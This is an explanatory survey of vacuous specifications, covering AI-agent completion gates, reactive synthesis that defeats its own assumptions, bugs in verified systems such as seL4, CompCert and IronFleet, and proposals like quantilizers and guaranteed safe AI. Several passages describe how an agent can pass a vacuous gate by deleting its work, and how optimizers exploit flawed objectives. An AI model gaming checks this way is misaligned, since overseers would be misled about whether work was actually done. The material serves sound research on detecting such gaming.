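Ankireddy and colleagues reported average coverage of about 88% on open-source chip designs. They also found five bugs in a flawed version of the OpenTitan chip from a 2024 hardware-security competition. The bugs are the better evidence because, unlike the coverage figure, they show that at least some of the properties expressed real requirements. Asking a language model for more properties until coverage is high enough may produce properties that involve a piece of logic without specifying its correct behavior.

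### Checks that an AI agent has finished its task

A related problem arises when software decides whether an AI agent has completed a task. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied the programs that make this decision, called *gates*. The agent cannot alter its gate, and its own claim to have finished does not affect the result. They call a gate vacuous if it passes when the files it should examine are missing or empty. An agent can satisfy such a gate in one attempt by deleting its work.

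One of their own gates had this fault. The agent's task was to repair a set of accounts, and the gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions. The agent's instructions forbade deleting transactions, but the gate did not check for deletions.

Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It took the names of known law reports from a reference file, searched the document for citations to those reports, and checked each one it found. The file did not include the F.3d series, so when a document cited the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", the search returned an empty list and the gate passed the document without checking anything.

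Because most of their gates are ordinary programs, Bhardwaj and colleagues used a method closer to mutation coverage than to replacing parts of formulas. They took work that a gate had correctly accepted, damaged it so that it no longer served its purpose, and ran the gate again. In a published catalogue of 69 tasks, they found 47 defects this way. They describe all 47 as vacuity, which seems too broad. By their breakdown, 34 gates accepted damaged work, some after an incomplete repair. Two rejected good work, and 11 correctly withheld a pass but reported that the check could not run.

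The usual repair was to make the gate confirm that the work exists before checking anything else. The accounts gate now requires all the original transactions to be present, so the agent can't delete any of them. Setting this minimum takes judgement, because a gate that requires too much will reject good work.

After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged outputs. That result means little, since the same kinds of damage had been used to find the faults. A second test therefore left the gates unchanged and used new kinds of damage that kept the outline of the work but removed its content, such as documents with headings and no text, or program functions that do nothing. The gates accepted 14 of these 60 outputs (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

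The initial count was 21 of 67, but the authors reviewed the 21 and excluded seven because the altered work still met the task's requirement. One task required that no test contain a fixed delay, and emptying the tests removed the delays. The exclusions look reasonable, but the authors had also written the gates and designed the damage. The rate applies to their own catalogue and to deliberately emptied outputs, so it doesn't estimate how often agents' unfinished work passes. It also isn't comparable with IBM's 20%, which was a share of properties.

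Ten of the 14 gates passed because the list they checked had become empty. One, for example, required every dataset's licence to be on an approved list, and no datasets remained. An eleventh, a test suite, had no records to check because the damage had removed them. The other three looked for required headings in legal documents but did not check for text under them. The authors had already found and repaired the same fault in another gate, but not in these three.

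## Automatically built controllers that defeat their own assumptions, 2006–2019

The arbiter's request property can also pass vacuously when a program designs the arbiter and finds a circuit that stops the other devices from sending requests.

Programs of this kind perform *reactive synthesis*. The engineer writes only the specification, and an algorithm searches for a system that satisfies it. The systems are "reactive" because they keep responding to an environment, as an arbiter responds to requests. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) describes the long-term hope as eliminating manual implementation.

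The algorithm treats the task as a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. A *strategy* fixes the system's choice after every possible history. It *wins* if it satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. If no strategy wins, the specification is *unrealizable*, and the tool reports this.

### Assumptions and guarantees

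For specifications in full temporal logic, the search can take a time that grows doubly exponentially with the length *n* of the formula. A function such as 2^(2ⁿ) passes four billion at *n* = 5. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2006), Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar proposed a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". It has *assumptions* about the environment and *guarantees* that the system must meet. Each of them can describe the initial state, limit what may happen at each step, or require something to happen infinitely often. Without the first two kinds, the form is

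(G F *a*₁ and … and G F *a*ₘ) → (G F *g*₁ and … and G F *g*ₙ).

Here G F *a* means that *a* is true infinitely often. The formula means that if the environment satisfies all the assumptions about it, the system meets all its guarantees.

*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) explains that the algorithm for GR(1) needs only a quadratic number of its basic steps. But GR(1) can't express some requirements, such as that a robot must eventually enter a stable zone and stay there for good. It can express many others, and *Spectra* (2019) lists robotics and device drivers among the applications.

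### A robot that blocks the corridor

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to an office. The only route is a corridor with room for one vehicle. A cleaner's trolley also uses the corridor, and it can always withdraw to a side room that the robot can't enter. In each round, the trolley moves or stays, and then the robot moves or stays. Neither can enter the corridor while the other is in it. The corridor is *clear* if it is empty at the end of a round.

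No strategy can guarantee deliveries against every possible trolley, since the trolley might park in the corridor for good. The engineer therefore assumes that the corridor is clear infinitely often and writes

G F clear → G F delivery.

The intended strategy is to wait until the trolley is out of the corridor, enter in the same round, and go on to the office in the next. The robot returns the same way. The corridor is empty after each crossing, so it is clear infinitely often and the parcels keep arriving. This fails only if the trolley parks there permanently, in which case the trolley, not the robot, makes the assumption false.

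The robot can also enter the corridor at the first opportunity and stay there. The corridor is then never clear again, so the assumption is false and the implication is true. This strategy wins even though the robot never delivers a parcel, and a model checker would confirm that it meets the specification.

### Why the search can return this strategy

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce strategies of this kind. They trace the problem to the way the standard algorithm ranks states. With a single assumption and a single guarantee, as in the corridor game, it sorts the winning states into layers:

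1. Layer 1 contains the states from which the robot can keep the corridor from being clear until it delivers a parcel, or for ever.
2. Layer 2 adds the states from which the corridor can become clear at most once more before the play reaches layer 1.
3. The algorithm adds further layers in the same way until no more states qualify.

It then removes any delivery after which the robot could not keep winning, and repeats the process until nothing changes. If the assumption holds, the corridor keeps becoming clear, and each time it does, the robot moves down a layer, until it delivers.

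A robot standing in the corridor is in layer 1 both because it can step into the office and deliver and because it can stay where it is. The ranking does not distinguish between these reasons, so a strategy built from it may keep the robot in the corridor instead of having it deliver.

The algorithm is also *complete*, meaning that it finds a winning strategy whenever one exists. Suppose the engineer forgets to include the office door in the model of the building. Deliveries are then impossible, and a report that the specification is unrealizable would alert the engineer to the mistake. But a strategy can still win by defeating the assumption, as blocking the corridor does, so the algorithm has to return such a strategy instead of reporting "unrealizable".

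### Outcomes that the implication treats as equal

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare the problem to a football coach who promises the owners a win, provided that none of his players gets injured. He can keep the promise by injuring one of them in the last few minutes. They express the preferences behind different synthesis methods as scores, of which only the order matters:

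| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions kept, guarantees met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions broken, guarantees met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions kept, guarantees not met | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions broken, guarantees not met | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Error-resilient methods responded to a related fault. Suppose a flight control system assumes that fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. Under standard scoring, it can stop serving every plane if 100 arrive, whereas error-resilient scoring rewards it for continuing. These methods don't necessarily help in the corridor, because most of them consider only the worst case. The trolley might park for good, so the highest score the robot can guarantee is 1, which it can also get by blocking the corridor.

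GR(1) tools already rule out some of this behaviour. Suppose a device must send infinitely many requests but may not repeat one before it receives a grant, and the arbiter must grant every request at the next step. If the arbiter never grants anything, the device must break one of its two assumptions, so the arbiter wins under the ordinary rule that the assumptions imply the guarantees. The stricter GR(1) rule requires the system to obey its step-by-step guarantees for at least as long as the environment obeys its step-by-step assumptions. The arbiter loses under this rule because it breaks its guarantee first.

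This protection disappears if the engineer requires only that each request eventually receive a grant. The arbiter cannot break that guarantee at any particular step, so it can again satisfy the specification by withholding all grants. The corridor specification has the same weakness, since neither half of it can fail at any particular step.

### Writing assumptions the system cannot break

One remedy is to change the specification. In *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications* (2010), Uri Klein and Pnueli studied *well-separated* specifications, in which the system can never force the environment to break its assumptions. An engineer can test for this by replacing the guarantee with "false", much as in the replacement test for vacuity. The corridor specification becomes G F clear → false. The robot can still win by standing in the corridor, so the original specification is not well-separated.

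The assumption is easy to repair in this case by requiring only that the *trolley* be out of the corridor infinitely often. The robot then gains nothing by blocking the trolley, because that keeps it out of the corridor. The assumption still holds, and the robot has to deliver.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, automated the diagnosis. Their tool shows the engineer a strategy the system can use to force a violation of the assumptions, and finds a minimal set of them that makes this possible. They ran it on 79 specifications and concluded that the fault was common. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that redundant parts were also common in such specifications.

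A system can sometimes break even a reasonable assumption. For example, two robots sharing a building may each need to assume that the other will reach its destinations, although either could block the other. Bloem and colleagues therefore call it a rather strong condition to require that the environment can keep its assumptions whatever the system does. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) instead leave the specification unchanged and search for controllers that never prevent the environment from keeping an assumption, even when they could.

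### Ranking systems by cooperation

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, give the example of a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to the pilot's own. It guarantees little jitter as long as the pilot's inputs are well-behaved. But those inputs depend on the forces already acting, so the stabilizer could meet its specification by provoking the pilot into erratic movements.

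Their remedy was to rank systems by how well they support the assumptions as well as the guarantees. A system may enforce a condition on every run, or it may only ensure that, at every point in a run, some continuation would satisfy the condition. Combining seven requirements of these two kinds gives 128 possibilities, but many are equivalent, leaving 15 distinct levels, one of them trivial. The procedure builds a system at the highest achievable level, and the system moves up if the environment's behaviour makes a higher level possible during a run.

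In one example, an IT provider promises to replace a customer's broken computer, or to repair it and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that any blockage on the road eventually clears, so the provider can escape its obligations by blocking the road itself. The hierarchy ranks this below sending a technician and leaving the road open, and ranks delivering new computers and leaving the road open highest of the three. But it doesn't rank sending a technician on an open road against always supplying a new computer while also blocking the road. The engineer has to choose between them, because the first does better on the assumptions and the second does better on the guarantees.

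The procedure takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does ordinary synthesis for full temporal logic, so it lacks the speed that made GR(1) attractive.

### Requiring at least one interesting run

In *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017), Bloem, Chockler and colleagues built the vacuity test into the search for a system. For each part of the specification that the test replaces, the system must have an interesting witness, a run in which that part matters. With two devices, the smallest correct arbiter alternates its grants whether or not the devices request them. The method rejects this arbiter and looks for one that can stop granting when the requests stop.

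They also removed clauses from three complete arbiter specifications and ran the tool on the rest. In all three cases the tool produced a system that satisfied the full specification, though they stress that this won't always happen. In at least two of the cases, the missing clauses limited unnecessary grants, and vacuity tests are good at finding that sort of fault. The search took longer on average than ordinary synthesis. For some specifications it could continue forever, because there is always a larger and less vacuous system, so the user decides when to stop.

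Requiring only one witness per replacement is a weak condition. In the corridor game, a robot could make deliveries for as long as the trolley stays in its side room, then block the corridor permanently once the trolley has come out and gone back. This robot passes because the run in which the trolley never comes out is the required witness.

### Leaving the environment a way to keep its assumptions

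Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck required a strategy to be *non-conflicting*, meaning that after any finite part of any play, the environment can still satisfy its infinitely-often assumptions. A strategy fails this test if it lets a robot settle in the corridor for good.

An engineer can't get the same effect by adding a clause to the GR(1) formula, because such a formula applies to each run separately, whereas this condition depends on which other continuations were available along the way. The three therefore added a fourth nested loop to the standard algorithm's three. It admits a state outside the assumption and guarantee sets to a layer only if the play can still get from there to the goal or to a lower layer. In the corridor game, the robot's ability to keep the corridor occupied is no longer enough.

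One test compared the new algorithm with the standard one in slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool. A robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with two rows of three cells. Each has two corners to visit infinitely often, and both have to pass through the middle. The standard algorithm sent the robot to one of the obstacle's corners as soon as the obstacle had moved away, and left it there. It also returned a blocking strategy for every larger maze of this kind. The new algorithm found strategies that let both the robot and the obstacle reach their corners.

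The new algorithm needs asymptotically the same number of basic steps as the standard one, but in these tests it was about ten times slower and produced much larger strategies. For a maze of 3 by 20 cells, the standard strategy had 64 states and took 21 seconds to compute, while the non-conflicting one had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds. When the obstacle could jump over the robot, so blocking no longer worked, the standard strategy grew to 3,926 states and the non-conflicting one had 6,000. Most of the size difference in the first test evidently arose because the standard strategy blocked the obstacle instead of carrying out the robot's task.

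If the engineer has left out the office door, no non-conflicting strategy exists, and a tool that requires one can report this. Majumdar and colleagues leave open what to build when some interference is unavoidable. They also note that their definition assumes a very flexible environment. In the maze, for example, the robot may leave the obstacle free to reach its next corner but not to go back and recharge first, which still blocks an obstacle that needs to recharge.

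The corridor game has a similar loophole. If the model includes the office door but nothing requires anyone to open it, a robot that waits in the corridor until someone does is non-conflicting, because someone always could. The robot waits forever if nobody opens the door.

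## Bugs in verified systems in use, 2009–2019

A synthesis tool can produce any program that satisfies its specification, including one that makes a robot block a corridor. Programmers who write code by hand are usually trying to build what their users want, and their code is then checked with a proof. From 2009 onward, several groups completed such proofs for programs thousands of lines long, and other researchers tested some of the verified programs.

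### What the seL4 proof covers

A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed was the first machine-checked correctness proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The proof covers most of seL4's 8,700 lines of C. The work took about 20 person-years, including time spent building new proof tools, and produced 200,000 lines of proof script.

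The kernel has two formal descriptions, both more abstract than the C code. The abstract specification describes what each operation does, and the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The proof establishes *refinement*, meaning that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and the executable specification allows only what the abstract specification allows.

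A program can refine a specification and still do very little. For example, seL4's abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, choose either the idle thread or any thread that is ready to run. A kernel that always chose the idle thread would comply, though it would never run a program. The executable specification rules this out by requiring the scheduler to choose threads in order of priority, with threads of equal priority taking turns.

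In verifying their kernel, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache handling and hardware were correct. They accepted a cynic's objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but replied that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and is much easier to reason about. The proof also rules out whole classes of bug. If the assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, follow a null pointer or enter an infinite loop.

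Before the main verification work began, student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The verification found 144 more, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the interrupt controller signalled "no interrupt" with 0xFF, but one line of code checked for a null value.

While proving that the executable specification refined the abstract one, the team also made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

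The list of assumptions has since shrunk. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler and linker on supported processors, so users don't have to trust either. The developers still review the assembly code, the boot code and the cache handling by hand.

### Random tests of the CompCert compiler

CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C, with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program requires. The proof depends on formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, so both are part of the specification and either may be wrong.

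In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe reporting bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including CompCert. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a number summarizing their final state. The tester compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the numbers. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which. Generating programs with only one correct meaning is difficult because the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, for which a compiler may produce anything.

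Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert 1.6 for the PowerPC processor miscompiled the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the result should be 1. The compiled code returned 0 because CompCert treated the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into the largest possible integer. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which processes the source code before the verified stages begin. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the conversions involved.

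Two other bugs came from the specification. For a function with a lot of local data, CompCert produced an instruction with the offset −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field can't hold a value below −32,768. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC left out this limit, so the proof covered an instruction that the real processor doesn't have. The developers had expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to catch such values, and it did.

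Csmith found many bugs in the other compilers' middle ends, which optimize the code, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of trying. This is good evidence for the value of the proof, because Yang and colleagues had designed Csmith to stress the middle end. But Csmith's programs did not use floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result doesn't extend to those features.

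### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can keep running if one crashes. The servers need a protocol to keep the copies consistent, even when the network loses, delays or duplicates messages. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. IronFleet and Verdi are meant to provide *linearizability*, meaning that clients see the same results as if one server handled all the requests one at a time. Chapar is meant to provide the weaker *causal consistency*, meaning that any client that sees an effect can also see its cause.

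The team read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and built a tool that duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They were not complete outsiders, since Xi Wang, one of the study's authors, had also worked on Verdi. They found 16 bugs:

| | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 34,000 | 54,000 | 20,000 | 108,000 |
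| Bugs in the protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bugs in interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Bugs in specifications | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bugs in verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The study took more than eight months and included a deliberate search for protocol bugs.

The interface code, called the *shim layer*, connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 bugs there caused servers to crash or hang. Verdi, for example, regularly saved a snapshot of its data to disk but erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

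One of Chapar's bugs violated causal consistency, the property that its proof covered. Suppose that client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers another copy of A's first message, and the server applies it again. Client C reads "Reply" from the second key but "NA" from the first, so it sees the reply but not the request that caused it. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can duplicate or drop packets. The developers correctly replied that causal consistency is guaranteed if communication has the properties stated in their formal model, but communication in the running system did not have them.

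The hardest Verdi bug to classify occurred in code that the Coq proof assistant generated from a verified function. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing entries ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. Fonseca and colleagues count this as an interface bug because the proof did not cover memory use, but a user whose server crashed might well blame the verified code.

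The three tool bugs were all in software around IronFleet's verifier, not in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. A build program read only the first message of the verifier's output, which could report no errors even when the underlying prover had crashed. After such a crash, the build program accepted every program, including one that asserted "false". The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries. A user who interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS was told that the files had passed.

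### Two mistaken specifications

Neither of the two specification bugs made the existing servers return wrong results, but either could have let a faulty program through.

The first concerned repeated requests in IronFleet. Suppose a client sends a server a request to add one to a counter, receives no answer, and sends it again. If the first request arrived, the server should recognize the second as a duplicate and not add one again. IronFleet's server did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification.

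IronFleet's developers confirmed that the server could execute a request more than once but did not consider this a bug. In their understanding, linearizability does not include executing each request exactly once, and the application running on the server could filter out duplicates itself. They already knew that this guarantee was missing and responded to the report by adding a comment to the code. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a bug because applications generally expect such a server to provide the guarantee.

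The specification may have matched what its developers meant by "linearizable", but users who understood the word differently would find it too weak. Fonseca and colleagues say the omission was not obvious to them at first either, so the comment was probably worth adding.

The second bug was a plain misformalization. Chapar's developers also used a model checker on example client programs. In one, a user uploads a photo and then posts the message "Uploaded". Another user checks for the post and, if it is there, fetches the photo. Under causal consistency the photo must be there too, and the program was supposed to report a fault if it was missing.

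The program instead reported a fault if the *post* was empty. It reached this check only after finding that the post contained "Uploaded", so the check could never fail. The first page of the Chapar paper, which Fonseca and colleagues reproduced in their slides, states the condition correctly, so the mistake arose in writing it as code. The developers only had to replace "post" with "photo" to fix it. A vacuity check might have caught the mistake, since the program's check gave the same result whatever happened to the photo.

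### Tools for testing a specification

Fonseca and colleagues proposed two ways to look for such faults before anyone relies on the proof. The first, which they call *negative testing*, applies the idea of mutation coverage to a program's source code. A tool changes part of a condition, blocks an update to a data structure or removes a statement, then reruns the verifier to see whether the altered program still passes.

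The tool makes random changes to functions that the developer selects. The team tried it on three IronFleet functions, to see how many attempts it would need to disable the handling of repeated requests and still pass verification. It needed 377, 18 and 8,015 on average. Some changes had to match in two layers of the code, and the search could take many attempts without guidance from a developer.

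The second proposal, *specification checking*, is to prove facts about the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's server specification with that of a simple counter application. They proved that one request to increase the counter could leave it at any value. A counter should not behave this way, so the proof reveals a missing requirement without relying on any particular implementation.

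They recommend that someone other than the specification's author write these tests, which might help with the shared misunderstandings that worried De Millo and colleagues. They also suggest verifying applications on top of the server, since an application's proof fails if it needs a guarantee that the server's specification lacks. The application's own specification could also be mistaken, however, and nothing checks it in the same way.

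These tools, together with the team's tests for interface code and verifiers, detect 13 of the 16 bugs, including the one about repeated requests but not the one in the photo check. The team built the tools after finding the bugs, so this figure doesn't measure how many new bugs the tools would catch.

### Comparison with unverified systems

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). Of the 555 confirmed bugs, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, they found no protocol bugs in three verified prototypes after months of searching, which suggests that the proofs prevented errors that experienced teams continue to make.

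The same numbers support a less favourable reading, that researchers had verified the part they could specify well and the remaining bugs were in the parts that nobody had specified. Only about 2% of the bugs in the sample were protocol bugs, whereas 70% were in storage and management tools, and no verified system had yet attempted many of those tools' features.

The two readings are compatible, as CompCert illustrates. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unverified front end and none in its verified optimizer, and the developer could respond by extending the proof.

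Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can break a property covered by its proof only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that hides it. Two such mistakes are unlikely to match by chance.

This explanation depends on how people write the code. IronFleet's programmers handled repeated requests, although no proof required it, because they were trying to build a useful server. The random search that disabled the feature was not guided by that goal, and for one function it needed only 18 attempts on average. The record of hand-written systems is therefore weak evidence about code produced by searching only for something that passes the verifier, which includes some code written by language models.

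### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

Sometimes each part of a system has a proof, but nobody has proved that the parts work together. When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it and the access point exchange four messages in a handshake to confirm that both know the password and to agree on a fresh key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes the encryption of the data that follows as a separate mechanism.

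The sender numbers its packets and uses the key *K* and the packet number *n* to compute a string of bits, the *keystream* *S*(*K*, *n*). It encrypts a packet *P* as

*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, *n*),

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 elsewhere. If a second packet *P*′ has the same key and number, the keystream cancels out:

*C* ⊕ *C*′ = *P* ⊕ *P*′.

An attacker who records both encrypted packets and knows the content of *P* can work out *P*′. The encryption is secure only if the sender never repeats a packet number with the same key.

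In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to force a device to repeat packet numbers under the same key. The device installs the key and sets the packet number to its initial value when it receives the third message of the handshake. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again, and the device reinstalls the same key and resets the packet number. An attacker within range can cause this by blocking the fourth message and passing on the repeated third one.

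The handshake was 14 years old and had been proved to keep the key secret. The attack does not refute that proof, because the attacker never learns the key. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, but Vanhoef (2017) pointed out in his slides that nobody had proved the handshake and encryption secure in combination. The handshake proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it could not include the requirement to install it only once. The Needham–Schroeder analysis had also remained valid but left out the behaviour that mattered.

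The fault was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so a program that followed the standard correctly was likely to be vulnerable, even if it had been proved correct against that standard. Some Linux and Android devices were more seriously affected because they erased the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested. When the third message arrived again, they installed an all-zero key.

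Vendors released patches, but at first no formal argument showed that the patches were sufficient. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later provided one, using the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks. The model covers the handshake, the encryption and a sleep mode together, and it lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. The known attacks appeared in the model when the patches were left out, which is a useful check on the model. The researchers proved that the keys remain secure once the patches are included. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding a standard of more than 3,000 pages.

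## The proposal to trust powerful AI only where proofs can check it, 2016–2026

Most people who verified kernels, compilers and protocols wanted software with fewer bugs. Some AI safety researchers became interested in proofs because they expected future AI systems to search for ways to meet an objective more thoroughly than any programmer would, and they doubted that people could write objectives precise enough to withstand this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that a formula used as a proxy for harm may match people's judgements in ordinary situations but stop matching them once an AI system optimizes it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The stronger the optimization, the more accurate the formula may need to be.

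One response is to search less hard. Another is to search at full strength, but only for outputs that a proof checker can judge.

### Quantilizers

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked out a way for an AI system to search less hard for the option that best meets its objective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it using the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. The objective doesn't mention market crashes, so a system that maximizes it has no reason to avoid causing one.

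Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the trades a human trader might make, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

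Choosing from the top 10% therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. The bound holds even for harms that nobody thought to mention in the objective.

The protection a quantilizer gives depends on *q*, the top fraction of actions it picks from. Suppose one human trade in a million crashes the market. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% causes a crash at most once in 10,000 trades. If it picks from the top millionth, the bound allows a crash on every trade. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares *q* to a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It also isn't clear where a trusted distribution would come from. Repeated choices weaken the protection further, because a harmful plan made of three steps, each from the top 10%, can become 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted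 distribution.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to a robot whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. The robot finds many states where the observed reward is above some threshold and picks one of them at random. If it finds 1,000 such states and at most 50 have false readings, its true reward averages at least 95% of the threshold. A robot that maximized the observed reward might choose one of the 50.

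The quantilizer's bound also limits its successes. If mathematicians have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a proof of some theorem, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of their attempts has at most a one-in-10-million chance. MIRI accepts that the method reduces the benefits of advanced AI along with the risks, and it removes almost all of the benefit on a problem this hard.

### Full-strength search with a proof checker

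A checker can determine whether a proof is valid, however strange the proof is, so there is less reason to restrict how an AI system searches for it. Stock trades have no such checker. The natural compromise is to allow full-strength search only for outputs that a trustworthy verifier can check, as in mathematics and some software.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. It would have no way to act on the outside world and would learn little about it, because its training covers mathematics and computer science. Their training method follows a 2020 proposal by Christian Szegedy, one of the 17 authors. Language models extract statements from the mathematical literature and formalize them, and a prover tries to prove the formal versions. If a formal statement has a proof and helps prove other statements,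 as its informal counterpart does, the system treats it as a correct translation and trains on it.

Requiring a statement to be useful makes sense, because one that is much too weak is easy to prove but rarely helps with anything else. A statement only slightly weaker than intended could still meet this requirement.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend this kind of control to the physical world. They call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood. Checking a proof also takes little computation, and the result doesn't depend on whether the system that found the proof shares human goals. This assumes the checker is sound. The false Collatz disproof showed that a checker can be unsound, but people can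 inspect and repair its small kernel far more easily than a large AI model.

Their plan relies on *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid. They consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and releases the virus from drones. The design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the attack could fail at any stage.

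Proponents expect neural networks to be too messy to verify directly. Instead, AI systems would write ordinary programs with proofs, or tools would extract such programs from trained networks. In a toy example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool turned a network that had learned addition into Python code. A proof in the verification language Dafny then established that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set.

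Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for powerful systems. Evaluators had studied ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Their alternative, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The following are among their examples:

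| Task | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translating C code into Rust | Which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do | Both programs behave the same, and the new one has none of the listed kinds of vulnerability |
| Driving a car | Other road users, the weather and the car's own components | A set of rules, some of which take priority over others |
| Screening DNA orders | How molecular structures relate to disease | Reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and accept beneficial ones |

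The proposal grades the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a black-box simulator trained on data to a model derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitive judgements of a panel of people to a complete account of everything humans might want. The proposal doesn't require the highest grade for every part.

The specification must also be something a system can satisfy completely. A system that maximizes profit can always try for more, but one that has met its specification has no reason to push further, which removes some of the pressure behind Goodhart's law. The specification can still be wrong, as it was for the robot that fully met its specification and still blocked the corridor.

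### Objections to the specification and the model

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. They suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Even this requirement can be met in unintended ways, such as by a computer that admits nobody or one whose password is "password". They mention elsewhere that the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years, during which a rule against launching without the correct code would still have been satisfied.

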